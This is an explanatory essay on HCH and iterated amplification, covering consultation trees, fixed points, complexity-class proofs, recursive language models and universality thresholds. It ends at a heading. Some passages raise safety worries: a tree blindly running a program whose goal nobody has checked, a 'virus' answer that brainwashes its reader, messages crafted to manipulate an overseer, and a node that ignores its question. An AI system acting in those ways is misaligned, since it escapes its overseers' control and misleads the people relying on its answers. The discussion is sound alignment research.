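# How capable can a tree of short human consultations become?

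## What a consultation tree is and what is claimed for it

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imaginary question-answering system from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and each works only for a short time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first published the idea under this name in January 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a critic of the plans built on it, suggested the recursive acronym.

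Much of the argument about HCH is about how capable it could become. Defenders hold that a large enough tree of short consultations could match any reasoning. Critics answer that it would get stuck, or would succeed only by running a program that none of the people in it understands.

### Hugh and his machine

The best-known text is *Humans Consulting HCH*, which paulfchristiano reposted on the forum LessWrong in 2018. It describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. This definition is recursive because the imitated Hugh also has the machine and can ask it questions, which yet another Hugh answers.

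These consultations form a tree. Hugh is at the root with the original question, the copies he consults are one level down, and the copies they consult are below them. Each node is one consultation, in which one person has a limited time to answer one question. We can call any arrangement like this a "consultation tree", whether people or AI models answer the questions. HCH is the idealized case with no limit on the number of nodes.

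Rafael Harth, in a comment under Christiano's post, pointed out that HCH is a family of systems with two settings, the person and the time each copy gets. Christiano's earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment*, on the website Arbital, gives the person a few days per question, while *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the non-profit Ought, gives them 15 minutes. In all versions, replies seem instant to the asker. Otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the root's own time limit, and delegating would be pointless.

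Ought also measures the size of the tree by the number of calls to the human worker. It writes f(x, n) for a procedure that takes a task x and makes at most n such calls. HCH is the case where n has no bound. When n is finite, each node receives a budget of calls, decides how many each sub-question may use, and gets back any left unused.

Ought's example is multiplying 351 by 5019. We'll suppose that everyone in the tree can add, append zeros and multiply by a single digit, but needs help to multiply by a larger number. Here is one way the tree could find the product.

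| Level | Question on the node's page | Sub-questions it asks | Replies it gets | Answer it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 351 × 5019? | 300 × 5019? 50 × 5019? | 1,505,700 and 250,950 | 1,761,669 |
| 2 | 300 × 5019? | 3 × 5019? | 15,057 | 1,505,700 |
| 2 | 50 × 5019? | 5 × 5019? | 25,095 | 250,950 |
| 3 | 3 × 5019? | none | none | 15,057 |
| 3 | 5 × 5019? | none | none | 25,095 |

The root adds the two replies to the remaining 1 × 5019 to get the answer. The tree has used five consultations. If the root started with a budget of ten and allowed four to each sub-question, each branch used two and returned two, leaving five. The person working out 3 × 5019 doesn't know it is part of a larger multiplication, and the root never sees how anyone arrived at 1,505,700.

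Factored cognition means solving problems in this way, through small pieces of thought by workers who do not share the whole context. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer, and someone asks you about a field of physics you have never heard of. Alone, you will probably fail. You can clearly do more if you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that you see their answers immediately. Each copy can then have 100 copies of its own, and so on. Arithmetic can obviously be done this way. It is much harder to say whether a field of physics can be learned this way, because the person who reads the first chapter runs out of time before anyone starts the second.

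Strong HCH, one of two variants that relax the rules, lets a message contain a pointer to an earlier node, so Hugh can ask a follow-up question of a copy he has already consulted. The tree can then carry state from one exchange to the next, whereas in the plain version a copy gives one answer and disappears.

In max-HCH, a search algorithm looks for the answer that a human who can consult max-HCH would score highest. The idealized form assumes a perfect search, so a node can obtain an answer that it could recognize but could not have produced.

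### Questions that go round in circles

Richard Kennaway, another commenter under the 2018 post, asked how the recursion ever ends. If Hugh responds to a question by putting it to the machine, a perfect copy of him does the same, and so does the copy's copy, and no one does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that this strategy fails and described one that works, in which Hugh answers whatever he can and splits up whatever is too complicated for him. For example, he might see that he could prove a conjecture if he had lemmas A, B and C, and ask for each separately. The copy who receives A might want Aa, Ab and Ac, and the copy who receives Aa writes down a proof. The tree finishes, although separate branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

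The consultation finishes because every chain of questions ends. Mathematicians call such a set of questions well-founded, and without this property the definition of HCH does not define a unique system.

J is the machine, treated as a function from questions to answers, and R^J is the answers Hugh gives when he can consult J. The definition requires that J = R^J, meaning that the machine gives the answers Hugh would give if he could consult it. Such a J is a fixed point. Christiano's Arbital essay used the same equation to define his "considered judgment" and noted that, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, at least one solution always exists if J can randomize its answers. The theorem does not guarantee that the solution is unique.

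Two contrived versions of Hugh show the difficulty. Suppose Hugh answers every yes-or-no question by putting it to the machine and repeating the reply. Then "always yes" and "always no" both satisfy the equation. If he instead reports the opposite of the machine's reply, no definite answer satisfies it. The only solution is to answer yes or no with equal probability, which is why the theorem needs randomness.

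The commenter cousin_it told Christiano that some of the fixed points might be weird. For example, HCH could return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. cousin_it also asked whether an approximation of HCH that doesn't simulate a great many humans would reach the right fixed point. Christiano agreed that when the queries are not well-founded, a whole class of solutions exists even after one has specified the human, and said that if a bad one is among them "you need to do work to rule it out".

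Christiano had considered this problem before. The Arbital essay describes a virus V, an answer that leads its reader to answer every question with V. He thought such an extreme case was unlikely because he could answer some questions directly, without looking at V. He worried more about milder versions spreading through a network of related questions, and about ordinary loops. For example, a tree that explores chess without accounting for repeated positions might give a drawn position any value. He preferred to address these problems by scrutinizing each step in great detail. If that failed, he would allow only well-founded questions.

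A finite budget removes the ambiguity. When every node must pass on less budget than it received, all chains end, and Hugh's behaviour determines the answers from the bottom level up. But the answers need not converge as the budget grows. The contrary Hugh's answer flips between yes and no with each added level, so no tree is large enough to settle his question. Claims about HCH's answers in the limit therefore depend on an assumption about how its members ask questions.

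### What the tree was for

The tree matters because of a training method called iterated amplification, not because anyone proposes to hire the people in it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents the method for tasks that are too complicated for a human to demonstrate or judge, which leaves a learning system without a reliable training signal. Iterated amplification builds that signal from solutions to easier subproblems. A person splits a hard question, passes the parts to copies of the current model and combines the replies. The person and the copies together are more capable than one copy, and this step is called capability amplification. A new model then learns to imitate the whole team in a single pass. It replaces the old model in the team, and the cycle repeats. In the paper's experiments, the method learned complex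 behaviour efficiently in algorithmic environments, which are very different from open-ended questions about physics or policy.

If training made the model M answer exactly as the team Amp(M) does, M would satisfy Hugh's equation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) states that the limit of the imitation-based version of the method is the fixed point of the Amp operator, which is HCH. So if the tree's capability has an upper bound, a system that faithfully imitates the tree has the same bound.

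The learning algorithm also limits how capable the tree can be. Christiano defined HCHᴾ as a prediction algorithm P's guess at what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P. Christiano did not know whether it would be as capable as P, but his intuition was that it probably would not be.

The reason for accepting such restrictions is safety. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* explains that the tree, in the limit, consists entirely of humans, whose conduct the designers can influence, so one can hope that all the optimization in the system comes from them. It also grants that those humans might carry out a misaligned policy by accident or on purpose. Christiano thought a more guarded human would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. He considered it an open question whether a prudent person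 could have both.

### What people mean by its power

Some of the disagreement about HCH comes from people judging different things. Adam Shimi, in *Epistemology of HCH*, distinguishes three readings.

HCH can be a philosophical abstraction that makes precise what a person's enlightened judgment on a question would be. HCH is then powerful if its answers match that judgment. Shimi's example of such research is an argument by Joe Collman that was originally about a different training method but raises a similar worry for HCH. If Hugh is a thoroughgoing altruist, he may ignore the question he received and return something more valuable to the world, such as progress on curing a cancer. HCH would then fail as an abstraction even though it had shown remarkable ability.

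HCH can be read as a step towards an alignment scheme, which makes it a target for engineers to approximate. They want to know how close a real system can get and whether it can compete with AI systems built in other ways. Shimi places Ought's experiments with human participants under this reading.

HCH also resembles a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a general-purpose computer, and one can ask which problems it solves and what resources it needs. No one can define a human formally, so theorists replace Hugh with an oracle, a black box that has whatever properties the proof needs. A theorem about such oracles can hold even if a group of real people fails at a programming puzzle.

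### Computation, understanding and size

Three claims about the tree are easy to run together, and they need quite different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the tree can compute anything a computer can. Ought argues that if the tree has pointers, which are short labels for pieces of data too long to read in one sitting, each node can execute one step of a universal Turing machine by looking only at the current spot on the tape. The claim is close to true by construction, though how much the tree can compute within a given budget is a separate question. It is also little evidence of intelligence, because the tree still has to come up with the right program.

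A stronger claim is that the tree can reach its answers through nodes that understand their part. People stepping through a Turing machine only read and write symbols, and the program they execute could be anything. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not see how many "little not-so-bright agents" could add up to a powerful understanding unless they were in effect running the code of an artificial general intelligence that they did not understand. Christiano replied that he was not assuming that a system made of aligned parts is automatically aligned. He wants to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimization internally, combine them in a way that raises capability without introducing such optimization, and repeat. This plan depends on the nodes understanding their part. If the capability comes from a program they execute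 blindly, nobody has checked what that program optimizes for, and the tree has lost its safety advantage even when its answers are correct.

The Arbital essay describes a tree that plays perfect chess but is far too large for any computer to run. To decide whether White wins, a node asks whether White wins after each of White's legal moves, and answers yes if any reply is yes. Any beginner could do a node's work and understand it completely. A model trained to imitate the tree might skip most of the tree's work, but only to the extent that it can find the answers with less computation.

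For messier problems, there is one concrete guess. Under the 2018 post, cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that HCH could solve with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day each, which comes to about 1.1 billion days, or three million years, of work. Christiano answered that getting from no calculus to general relativity was "in the ballpark", at least with pointers, though he said it was hard to know and most people were less optimistic. cousin_it objected that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day inside the tree would look like. Christiano did not reply in the thread. The objection is a good one, because the guess depends on a billion unconnected days being worth roughly as much as three million years of a single physicist's life.

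How large a tree would have to be to matter depends on the task. Alignment researchers most often have in mind a pivotal act, a world-altering task that would end the period of acute risk from advanced AI. Christiano's earlier essay describes a similar threshold, a machine more productive than any combination of humans, which could then design a better successor. A tree that falls short of this might still be a useful and safe research assistant, but people would need another way to deal with the danger from more capable systems built by other methods.

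## How much computation a tree can carry out

To prove theorems about the tree, researchers replace Hugh with a procedure whose abilities have exact limits, usually one that runs in polynomial time. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. The yes-or-no problems that such procedures can solve form the class P, which complexity theorists treat as roughly the problems that stay manageable as they get bigger. A tree with such a procedure in every node can go well beyond P. How far it can go depends on the depth of the tree, the length of the messages, and whether a node can refer to data that is not on its page.

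### Deciding a quantified formula

The standard example is a quantified Boolean formula. A Boolean formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and a quantified one also puts "there exists" or "for all" in front of each variable. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, a paper on language models that erase their own working, give this small one:

There exists x₁, for all x₂, there exists x₃: (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃)

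The formula is true if we can pick a value for x₁ such that, whichever value an opponent picks for x₂, we can still pick an x₃ that makes both brackets true.

To decide it, the root sets x₁ to true and asks one child whether the rest holds, then sets x₁ to false and asks another. Because x₁ has "there exists" in front of it, one yes is enough for the root to answer yes. The children do the same with x₂, but "for all" means that each of them needs a yes from both of its own children. The nodes at the bottom receive a formula with every variable filled in and check it. The answer here is yes, because setting x₁ to true makes the first bracket true regardless of the other variables. If x₂ is true, the second bracket is true as well, and if x₂ is false, setting x₃ to false makes it true.

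No node has a difficult task, but each variable doubles the tree's width, so a formula with n variables needs n levels below the root and 2ⁿ nodes at the bottom. For n = 30, that is about 1.07 billion nodes, which would take a single worker about 2,000 years at one minute each.

The worker would need very little paper, though. They could follow one branch to the bottom, note the answer, go back up a level and try the other value. They would need to keep only the pages between the root and their current position, at most 31 pages for 30 variables. After finishing a branch, they could throw away everything except its yes or no. Yang and colleagues measured this saving for formulas with ten variables. A complete record of the search ran to as many as 151,661 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and erasing finished branches cut the longest text in use to 649 tokens.

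The class PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding quantified formulas is in PSPACE because the worker needs only a small pile of pages. It is also as hard as any problem in the class, since a polynomial-time procedure can rewrite any instance of another PSPACE problem as a quantified formula.

The rewriting works by repeatedly halving the running time. A machine with S bits of memory has about 2^S possible states, so it either finishes within that many steps or runs forever. Asking whether it gets from its starting state to "accept" in 2^S steps is the same as asking whether there exists a halfway state such that, for both halves of the journey, the machine can cover that half in 2^(S−1) steps. After S halvings, the question is about a single step, which any node can check. "There exists" and "for both" become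 the quantifiers of the formula. Savitch used this method in 1970 to prove a well-known theorem about memory. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) points out that his proof is itself a recursive subroutine with a limited stack of open calls.

So the root can rewrite any PSPACE problem as a formula and leave the rest to the tree. A tree with polynomially many levels and pages of polynomial length can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because our single worker can evaluate it with polynomial memory. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

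### Running a machine one step per node

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger (2020) analysed HCH and several other alignment proposals in this way. He assumes a human who can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing harder, and who can consult a trained model with no work beyond writing the question and reading the reply. He also assumes that training has worked perfectly, so the model gives exactly the answers the human would give with its help, and he sets no limit on how much computation the model uses. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy that makes the perfectly trained model always right. Imitating one human who has no one to consult accesses only P.

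His first proof for plain HCH simulates a Turing machine, one step per node. Each node's question gives the machine's internal state, the symbol under its head and the tape on both sides. The node works out one step, sends the updated description to a single child and passes the child's answer back up unchanged. The last node sees that the machine has halted and answers accept or reject. Every node has to copy the whole tape, so the tape must stay polynomial in length, which is why the proof reaches PSPACE. The tree in this proof is one long chain, possibly with exponentially many nodes, whereas the formula tree reaches the same class with few levels and many branches.

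Under the post, a commenter sketched a way to do better. Hubinger replied that he was already working on a similar proof, which he published as *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). Weak HCH is another name for the plain version. In this proof, a node is asked which symbol is at a given position on the tape at a given step, so no node ever sees the tape itself. The node can work out the answer by asking what state the machine was in one step earlier, what was under its head, and what was in the nearby cells. The answers for step 0 are known from the start. The root asks for the machine's state at a step so late that the machine must already have halted.

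The proof works because, even if a machine runs for exponentially many steps, each step's number has only polynomially many digits, so a question about that step stays short. Plain HCH can therefore solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is provably larger than P.

A question about the machine's state leads to three questions about the step before, and most of those lead to more, so a machine that runs for 1,000 steps needs at least 2^1000 consultations. Only about a million of these questions are distinct, so a system that stored and reused answers, as Ought suggests, could work with about a million consultations. Plain HCH doesn't store answers, and its tree has to be as deep as the computation is long.

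Pointers remove the limit on the tape. Hubinger's proof for strong HCH uses them the way Ought's construction does, so each node looks only at the current position on the tape. The tree can then run any machine that is known to halt, so it can solve every problem in the class R, which contains the yes-or-no problems that some program can settle in finite time.

One commenter doubted that we can learn much from such results about anything people could build. He argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so nobody can train the perfect model that the proofs assume, and the existing safety arguments are about that model. Someone replied, agreeing that arguments about the perfect model don't automatically carry over to imperfect ones and saying that researchers need guarantees that hold for both. Hubinger described the proofs as "something like analogies" for how powerful the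 proposals are in theory. That seems right. The proofs rank designs by what each could do with unlimited resources, and this ranking can be informative even if no one ever builds the top-ranked design.

### Why the tree is a finite table

Plain HCH can't solve problems outside EXP, as a counting argument shows. Suppose each node reads a page of at most B bits, which includes its question and all the replies it gets. Suppose also that the node is deterministic and has no memory outside the page. A page of B bits has at most 2^B different contents, so there are at most 2^B different questions. Each question has one answer, because every copy of the node that receives it does the same thing, as do all the copies below. The entire tree, however large, is therefore equivalent to a table with at most 2^B rows, one for each question.

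The table also limits how deep a useful tree can be. A chain that returns to the same question never ends, so in a tree that finishes, every question on a path is different, and no path is longer than 2^B nodes. (If nodes have budgets, the remaining budget counts as part of the question.) With B = 20 there are 1,048,576 possible questions, so allowing more levels than that would not help. In the complexity results, B grows polynomially with the input, so a computer can fill in the whole table in exponential time. Plain HCH with deterministic polynomial-time nodes therefore decides exactly the problems in EXP, as long as no question leads back to itself.

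For a human reader, the number of rows is hardly a restriction. A page of 3,000 characters at eight bits each has 24,000 bits, and 2^24,000 has more than 7,000 digits. The page length is a tighter restriction, because nothing longer than a page can enter the tree. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items. The first node can't receive the list, so it has nothing to divide among its children, and extra consultations don't help.

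The complexity classes obscure this problem because a polynomial-time node gets more time and longer messages when the problem is bigger, while Hugh gets fifteen minutes whatever the question is. Another commenter under Hubinger's post made a similar point about people. He said he could solve any satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability is a famously hard type of problem, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. P describes how effort grows with the size of a problem, so knowing that a problem is in P isn't enough to work out whether a particular person can finish a particular case of it in an afternoon.

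With pointers, a tree is no longer limited to a finite table of answers, because the same page can lead to different answers. A node that sees "find the largest number in list #1" may do the same thing every time, but its answer depends on what #1 refers to. A finite table of rules still determines what a node does with each possible page, and Ought wants to keep the visible part of each page to a fixed size so that the human's policy stays finite. But that policy now controls an unlimited memory, which is the structure of a Turing machine: a finite set of rules with an unlimited tape.

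This extra power has drawbacks. If the answer depends on every item in a list of a million, every item must still appear on some node's page, and the tree needs enough consultations for that. Nodes also have to act on material they haven't read, so they depend on labels and on other nodes' descriptions, and the scheme needs a store that always returns exactly what someone put into it. The guarantee about depth is lost too. One can detect a loop in a finite table by counting, but no general method can determine in advance whether a program with unlimited memory will ever stop.

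| What the design allows | What the tree can decide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One node with no one to consult | P | The node runs in polynomial time |
| Messages of polynomial length, polynomially many levels | PSPACE | One path from top to bottom fits in a small memory |
| Messages of polynomial length, any number of levels | EXP | The number of a step is short even if there are exponentially many steps |
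| Pointers to stored data, any number of levels | R | The memory outside the page has no limit |

### Language models that call themselves

A language model has its own version of B, its context, which is the limited stretch of text it can read at once. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes every intermediate step into its context and keeps it there, so the context has to be about as long as the computation. With a context of polynomial length, a model that reasons this way can solve only problems in P.

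The model in *PENCIL* marks where each piece of working begins and ends, and a simple rule then deletes the working and keeps the answer. Yang and colleagues prove that a fixed transformer (the standard design for language models) can use this method to run any Turing machine, with a context proportional to the memory the machine uses and a number of generated tokens proportional to its running time. With a polynomial context, it can therefore solve any problem in PSPACE, as the worker could by throwing away finished pages.

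They also trained small models on quantified formulas, with a context of 2,048 tokens. With erasing, the model correctly decided all 100 test formulas with ten variables. Without erasing, the record was far too long for the context, and the model got 73 per cent right according to the paper's table, or 61 per cent according to its text. Both figures are close to the 66 per cent that a model got without writing any working.

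*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* comes closer to HCH. The model can call a fresh copy of itself, which sees only its own subtask and returns only its answer, and that copy can make calls of its own. The theorems measure the context S, which must be at least as long as the input, and the depth of the calls:

- With no limit on depth, the model can solve any problem that takes time 2^O(S), where O(S) means "at most a constant times S".
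- With a constant number of levels, it can solve the problems that need memory proportional to S. It could do that without any calls, by summarizing its work from time to time and deleting the original.

The proof of the first result uses the same technique as Hubinger's proof for EXP. Each call holds the input and a few extra tokens that specify a time step and a position on the tape. The paper also proves matching upper bounds, which hold even if a more elaborate program controls when to make calls and how to use the replies. These bounds imply that, in theory, a system in which one main model hands out tasks to assistants that can't delegate further has no more computational power than one model that takes good notes.

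However, recursion doesn't shorten the input that a call has to read. Yang and colleagues give the example of a fact hidden in a very long document, where recursion helps only once the model has the relevant passage in front of it or some other way to fetch it. They also note that the calls may have to go exponentially deep, and that without stored answers the model may repeat the same work many times. The human tree has the same problems. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist for an idealized transformer, but not that training would find them.

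### Running a program and finding one

All of these proofs start from a known program. We could fill in every level of the formula tree because we already knew how to decide quantified formulas. In Hubinger's definition, too, each problem in a class comes with its own strategy for the human to follow, without specifying how the human would think of it.

A third commenter under Hubinger's post illustrated the gap with Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. Printing a proof is extremely easy computationally, because a program can contain the proof and print it. That program existed as a mathematical object in 1700, but it was no use to anyone. The commenter's more practical example was estimating the aerodynamic efficiency of a new wind turbine design when no one has a good method for doing so. The calculation might need little computation, and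 all the difficulty would be in inventing the method.

The experiments with recursive models also start from a known program. In one of them, Yang and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on records of a standard backtracking algorithm solving satisfiability puzzles. The model then solved 64 per cent of puzzles that were harder than any it had trained on. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the best of the general-purpose models they compared it with, all now well behind the leading systems, reached 53 per cent. The result shows that a model can carry out a search in small isolated pieces and extend it somewhat beyond its training, but it is not evidence that the model could have come up with backtracking itself.

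A model that could represent the right procedure may still learn a different one in training. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare a recursive model with an ordinary one that sees the entire record of the computation. They prove that the ordinary model can imitate the recursive rule with little overhead. On problems like those in training, the ordinary model eventually matches the recursive one, though it needs more examples. On somewhat longer problems, its accuracy collapses, while the recursive model stays accurate.

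This happens because the full record contains accidental clues. For example, if the result of an inner step always equals the final answer during training, the ordinary model can learn to copy that result, because copying is simpler than calculating. A recursive model isn't given the inner working, so it can't use the clue. This is a point in favour of trees, since the narrow view that hides the whole problem from a node also makes it learn its own part properly. But the training examples again came from runs of the correct rule.

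With an unlimited budget, a tree could find its program by brute force, testing every program in order of length. Some node would have to recognize when a program had succeeded, which is easy for a satisfiability puzzle and much harder for a theory of physics. The number of candidates also doubles with each additional bit, so there are more than 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is about the length of a twelve-letter word.

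## How capable each consulted person must be

Brute force won't find a theory of physics, so people in the tree have to come up with good ideas. Someone has to think of backtracking, and someone has to notice that it works. A person who isn't capable enough can do neither, and it is not obvious that a billion copies of that person could. The universality threshold is the ability each person needs for larger trees to keep improving instead of getting stuck. Universality is the stronger claim that the tree can match any reasoning, given a large enough budget.

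In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano writes that the prospects of iterated amplification seem to depend on whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. He allows that some kinds of reasoning may work even though people fundamentally can't understand them. His plan doesn't need everyone to be above the threshold, because if one person qualifies, the designers can fill the whole tree with copies of that person. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post on the forum, accordingly lists as a key assumption only that "at least some human experts" can reach arbitrarily high capability by repeated amplification.

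### Policies that amplification cannot reach

Christiano gave the question a more precise form in *Capability amplification* (2016). A policy is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, so a person, a trained model and a whole tree are all policies. Amplification takes a policy A and builds a better one, A⁺, usually by using A many times. In his example, A can't answer whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water, but A⁺, a person who has 20 seconds and can consult A, can. The person asks A how to quantify solubility, and then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. A replies 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person answers that sugar is about six times more soluble.

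A⁺ is also far slower than A. Christiano allows a day to run A⁺ when A takes one second. A commenter explained why amplification can't be fast and use little computation if it has only a weak policy to work with. If it could, repeating it from a neural network with random weights would produce an arbitrarily good policy. The improvement has to come from a lot of extra time and computation, or from the person doing the amplifying.

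The consulted person matters more than the starting policy. Christiano lets the process begin with a policy that outputs nothing. Amplifying it gives whatever the person can do unaided in a day. The next round gives what the same person can do with helpers of that quality, and so on. If we unfold the definitions, every round is an arrangement of calls to one human, as in HCH. So as long as a human takes part in every round, the threshold applies to the human and the rules for consulting, and the first model could be useless. If trained models do all the splitting and combining, they have to meet the threshold themselves.

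Between rounds, training has to compress A⁺ into a fast policy, for example one that fits into a ten-layer network. Christiano calls a policy C reachable from A if a chain of fast policies leads from A to C, each no better than the amplification of the one before. An obstruction divides the policies into a lower set and an upper set so that amplifying a policy in the lower set never produces one as good as any in the upper set. A process that starts in the lower set therefore stays there, however many rounds it runs. If a policy is unreachable from A, some obstruction has A in its lower set and that policy in its upper set.

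Christiano imagines that his brain contains a random function that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn the value for a string is to read it to him, one bit per second. If the amplification procedure lasts a day, nobody can read him a string longer than 86,400 bits. The lower set contains the policies that use only his answers to strings of that length or shorter. No combination of these policies can reveal the value for a longer string.

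How much this matters depends on what the function encodes. If it encodes only random bits, any other random bits would work just as well. If it encodes facts about what people value, Christiano thinks the loss is tolerable, because an agent with only a basic grasp of human values could still avoid terrible outcomes and keep people in control while it learned more. The loss is worrying if the function encodes how to make accurate predictions, because a competing system that had it could outperform anything the process can reach.

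Christiano's definition of "reachable" requires only that each policy in the chain be *no better* than the amplification of the previous one, so the process may step to a worse policy if that one amplifies further. One reader objected that there could be exponentially many worse policies to choose from and no clear way to pick the right one. A policy can therefore count as reachable even if nobody would find the path to it.

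### A toy curve

It's easier to see how a threshold differs from a ceiling if we pretend that ability is a single number, c. Let f(c) be the ability of a small tree, one person with ten helpers, when everyone in it has ability c. A tree whose nodes are themselves small trees is just a larger tree, so we can find the ability of larger and larger trees by applying f again and again. The following formula is purely an illustration, and the numbers don't come from any measurement:

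f(c) = 5c² / (c² + 4)

| Times enlarged | Nodes of ability 0.9 | Nodes of ability 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 1.68 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 2.58 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 3.55 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 3.91 |

At c = 1, the small tree is exactly as able as its nodes. This fixed point is an unstable threshold, because nodes slightly below it lose ability and nodes slightly above it gain. A second fixed point, at c = 4, is a stable ceiling, so trees that start above 1 approach 4 and stop improving. A tree whose nodes are below either fixed point cannot get past that point.

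If we use f(c) = c² instead, the threshold stays at 1 but the ceiling disappears. So a threshold isn't enough to make a tree universal. Showing that trees of a certain kind of node improve on their members many times over doesn't prove that they can match any reasoning.

The fall to zero in the middle column is unrealistic. A person who is free to ignore the replies should do about as well as they would alone, so a real tree below the threshold would mostly just fail to improve. It would get worse only if the rules forced people to split questions they should have answered whole, or if some ability was lost in each round of training. Treating ability as one number is also a simplification. One person may know more about Berkeley's culture and another about Wikipedia's, so that neither is the better policy overall. Christiano's definition of an obstruction can handle such cases because it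 compares whole policies.

### An overseer with a billion answers

Christiano has proposed making the nodes much less capable than people. He would give each node only simple questions, because a clever enough message might manipulate its reader. He calls such a node an "impoverished overseer", which can respond only to the billion most common queries. He accepts that a tree of these overseers would lose abilities that individual people have. For example, it might recommend a dictionary because it can't translate French.

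Christiano needs to know whether enough copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily smart, or whether they would get stuck. Even an arbitrarily smart group would never be able to solve some problems because it lacked the knowledge. Christiano thinks this could be acceptable if the group learned to make good use of outside information, including human experts.

If the impoverished overseer is universal, there is a small core for reasoning. One could record a human's answer to each of the billion queries in a lookup table, then produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by consulting the table often enough, without further help from the human. Picking out one of a billion entries takes only 30 bits, far fewer than a page of text holds.

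The table alone can't make the core universal, because a plain tree with a billion possible questions can give at most a billion different answers. The tree would also need pointers and an outside memory, which Christiano's preferred design provides. The table would then serve the same purpose as a processor's instruction set.

An instruction set that can run any program needs only a few dozen rules, so a core that only had to do that would need far fewer than a billion entries. The other entries would have to contain judgement about what to try next, when to distrust a result and which program is worth writing. Nobody knows how many entries that takes. Christiano argues that some core exists if humans are universal at all, because a table covering all the questions a human could articulate in a lifetime would be one. But that table would be astronomically large, and the argument gives no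 reason to expect a small one. He thought that finding a small core would require a better understanding of intelligence, and he recommended the problem to researchers with philosophical interests. He expected the core to automate the way people work through hard philosophical questions, without containing the answers.

Christiano estimated that if amplification works well, there is about a 50 per cent chance that it uses an explicit core that people understand, and about a 50 per cent chance that it uses a messy core learned from humans. An explicit core would make the tree much easier to analyse and perhaps to verify. People who fill the nodes with language models are in effect relying on a messy core, because the models learned their responses from human text.

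In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch uses the term "jump to universality" for the moment when a system's repertoire stops being limited. One of his examples is the Difference Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century to print mathematical tables. The operator set certain cogs to prepare it for each table. Babbage realized that punched cards could set the cogs instead, and then that the machine could punch new cards for its own later use and choose which card to read next. With these additions it became the Analytical Engine, which could in principle compute anything a modern computer can. Deutsch notes that the Difference Engine's physical parts had already come remarkably close to universality.

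The comparison gives Christiano's case some support, because a modest addition can remove a limit altogether, and a machine just below the threshold can look much like one just above it. But Babbage's advance was in what the machine could compute. Someone still had to devise the programs, and critics of HCH doubt that a tree of weak nodes could do that.

### From chimpanzees to Fermat's Last Theorem

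The most explicit argument that ordinary people are above the threshold is in Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018). Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views. According to Zhu, Christiano thinks that most humans past some level of intelligence are universal reasoners and that chimpanzees are not. The reasoning is that every difficult insight comes from a chain of smaller and easier ones, so someone who can manage the small ones will eventually reach the difficult one.

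Zhu illustrates this with IQ. Suppose that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that each 20-point drop in IQ, from 180 down to 120, makes progress take 100 times as long. A person with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. Zhu thinks this conclusion sounds absurd only because we have poor intuitions about what two billion years of reflection could achieve.

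Two billion years of work is about 730 billion days, and an idealized tree of one-day consultations with ten queries per person needs only thirteen levels to exceed that. If the exchange rate were 1,000 instead of 100 at every step, the total would be a thousand times larger, and the tree would need three more levels. The exact rates therefore hardly matter to the argument, as long as they are finite.

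By Christiano's own account, no number of chimpanzee-years would add up to the proof, so the exchange rate must become infinite somewhere between chimpanzees and a person with an IQ of 180. Zhu's calculation assumes that this happens below 120, but gives someone who suspects that it happens at 150 no reason to change their mind. Applying the calculation to a tree also assumes, as Christiano's guess about general relativity did, that unconnected days of work can achieve as much as one long life.

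The rates near the top may be steep. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues from Einstein's career that, near his level, a relatively small difference in intelligence can make a large difference in what someone accomplishes. A person slightly better than everyone else at seeing deep connections might solve particular research problems much faster. One physicist's career is weak evidence for a general law, and even a steep rate is finite. But any real tree has a limited budget, so a factor of a thousand may decide whether it gets an answer.

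### The wheel and the Go network

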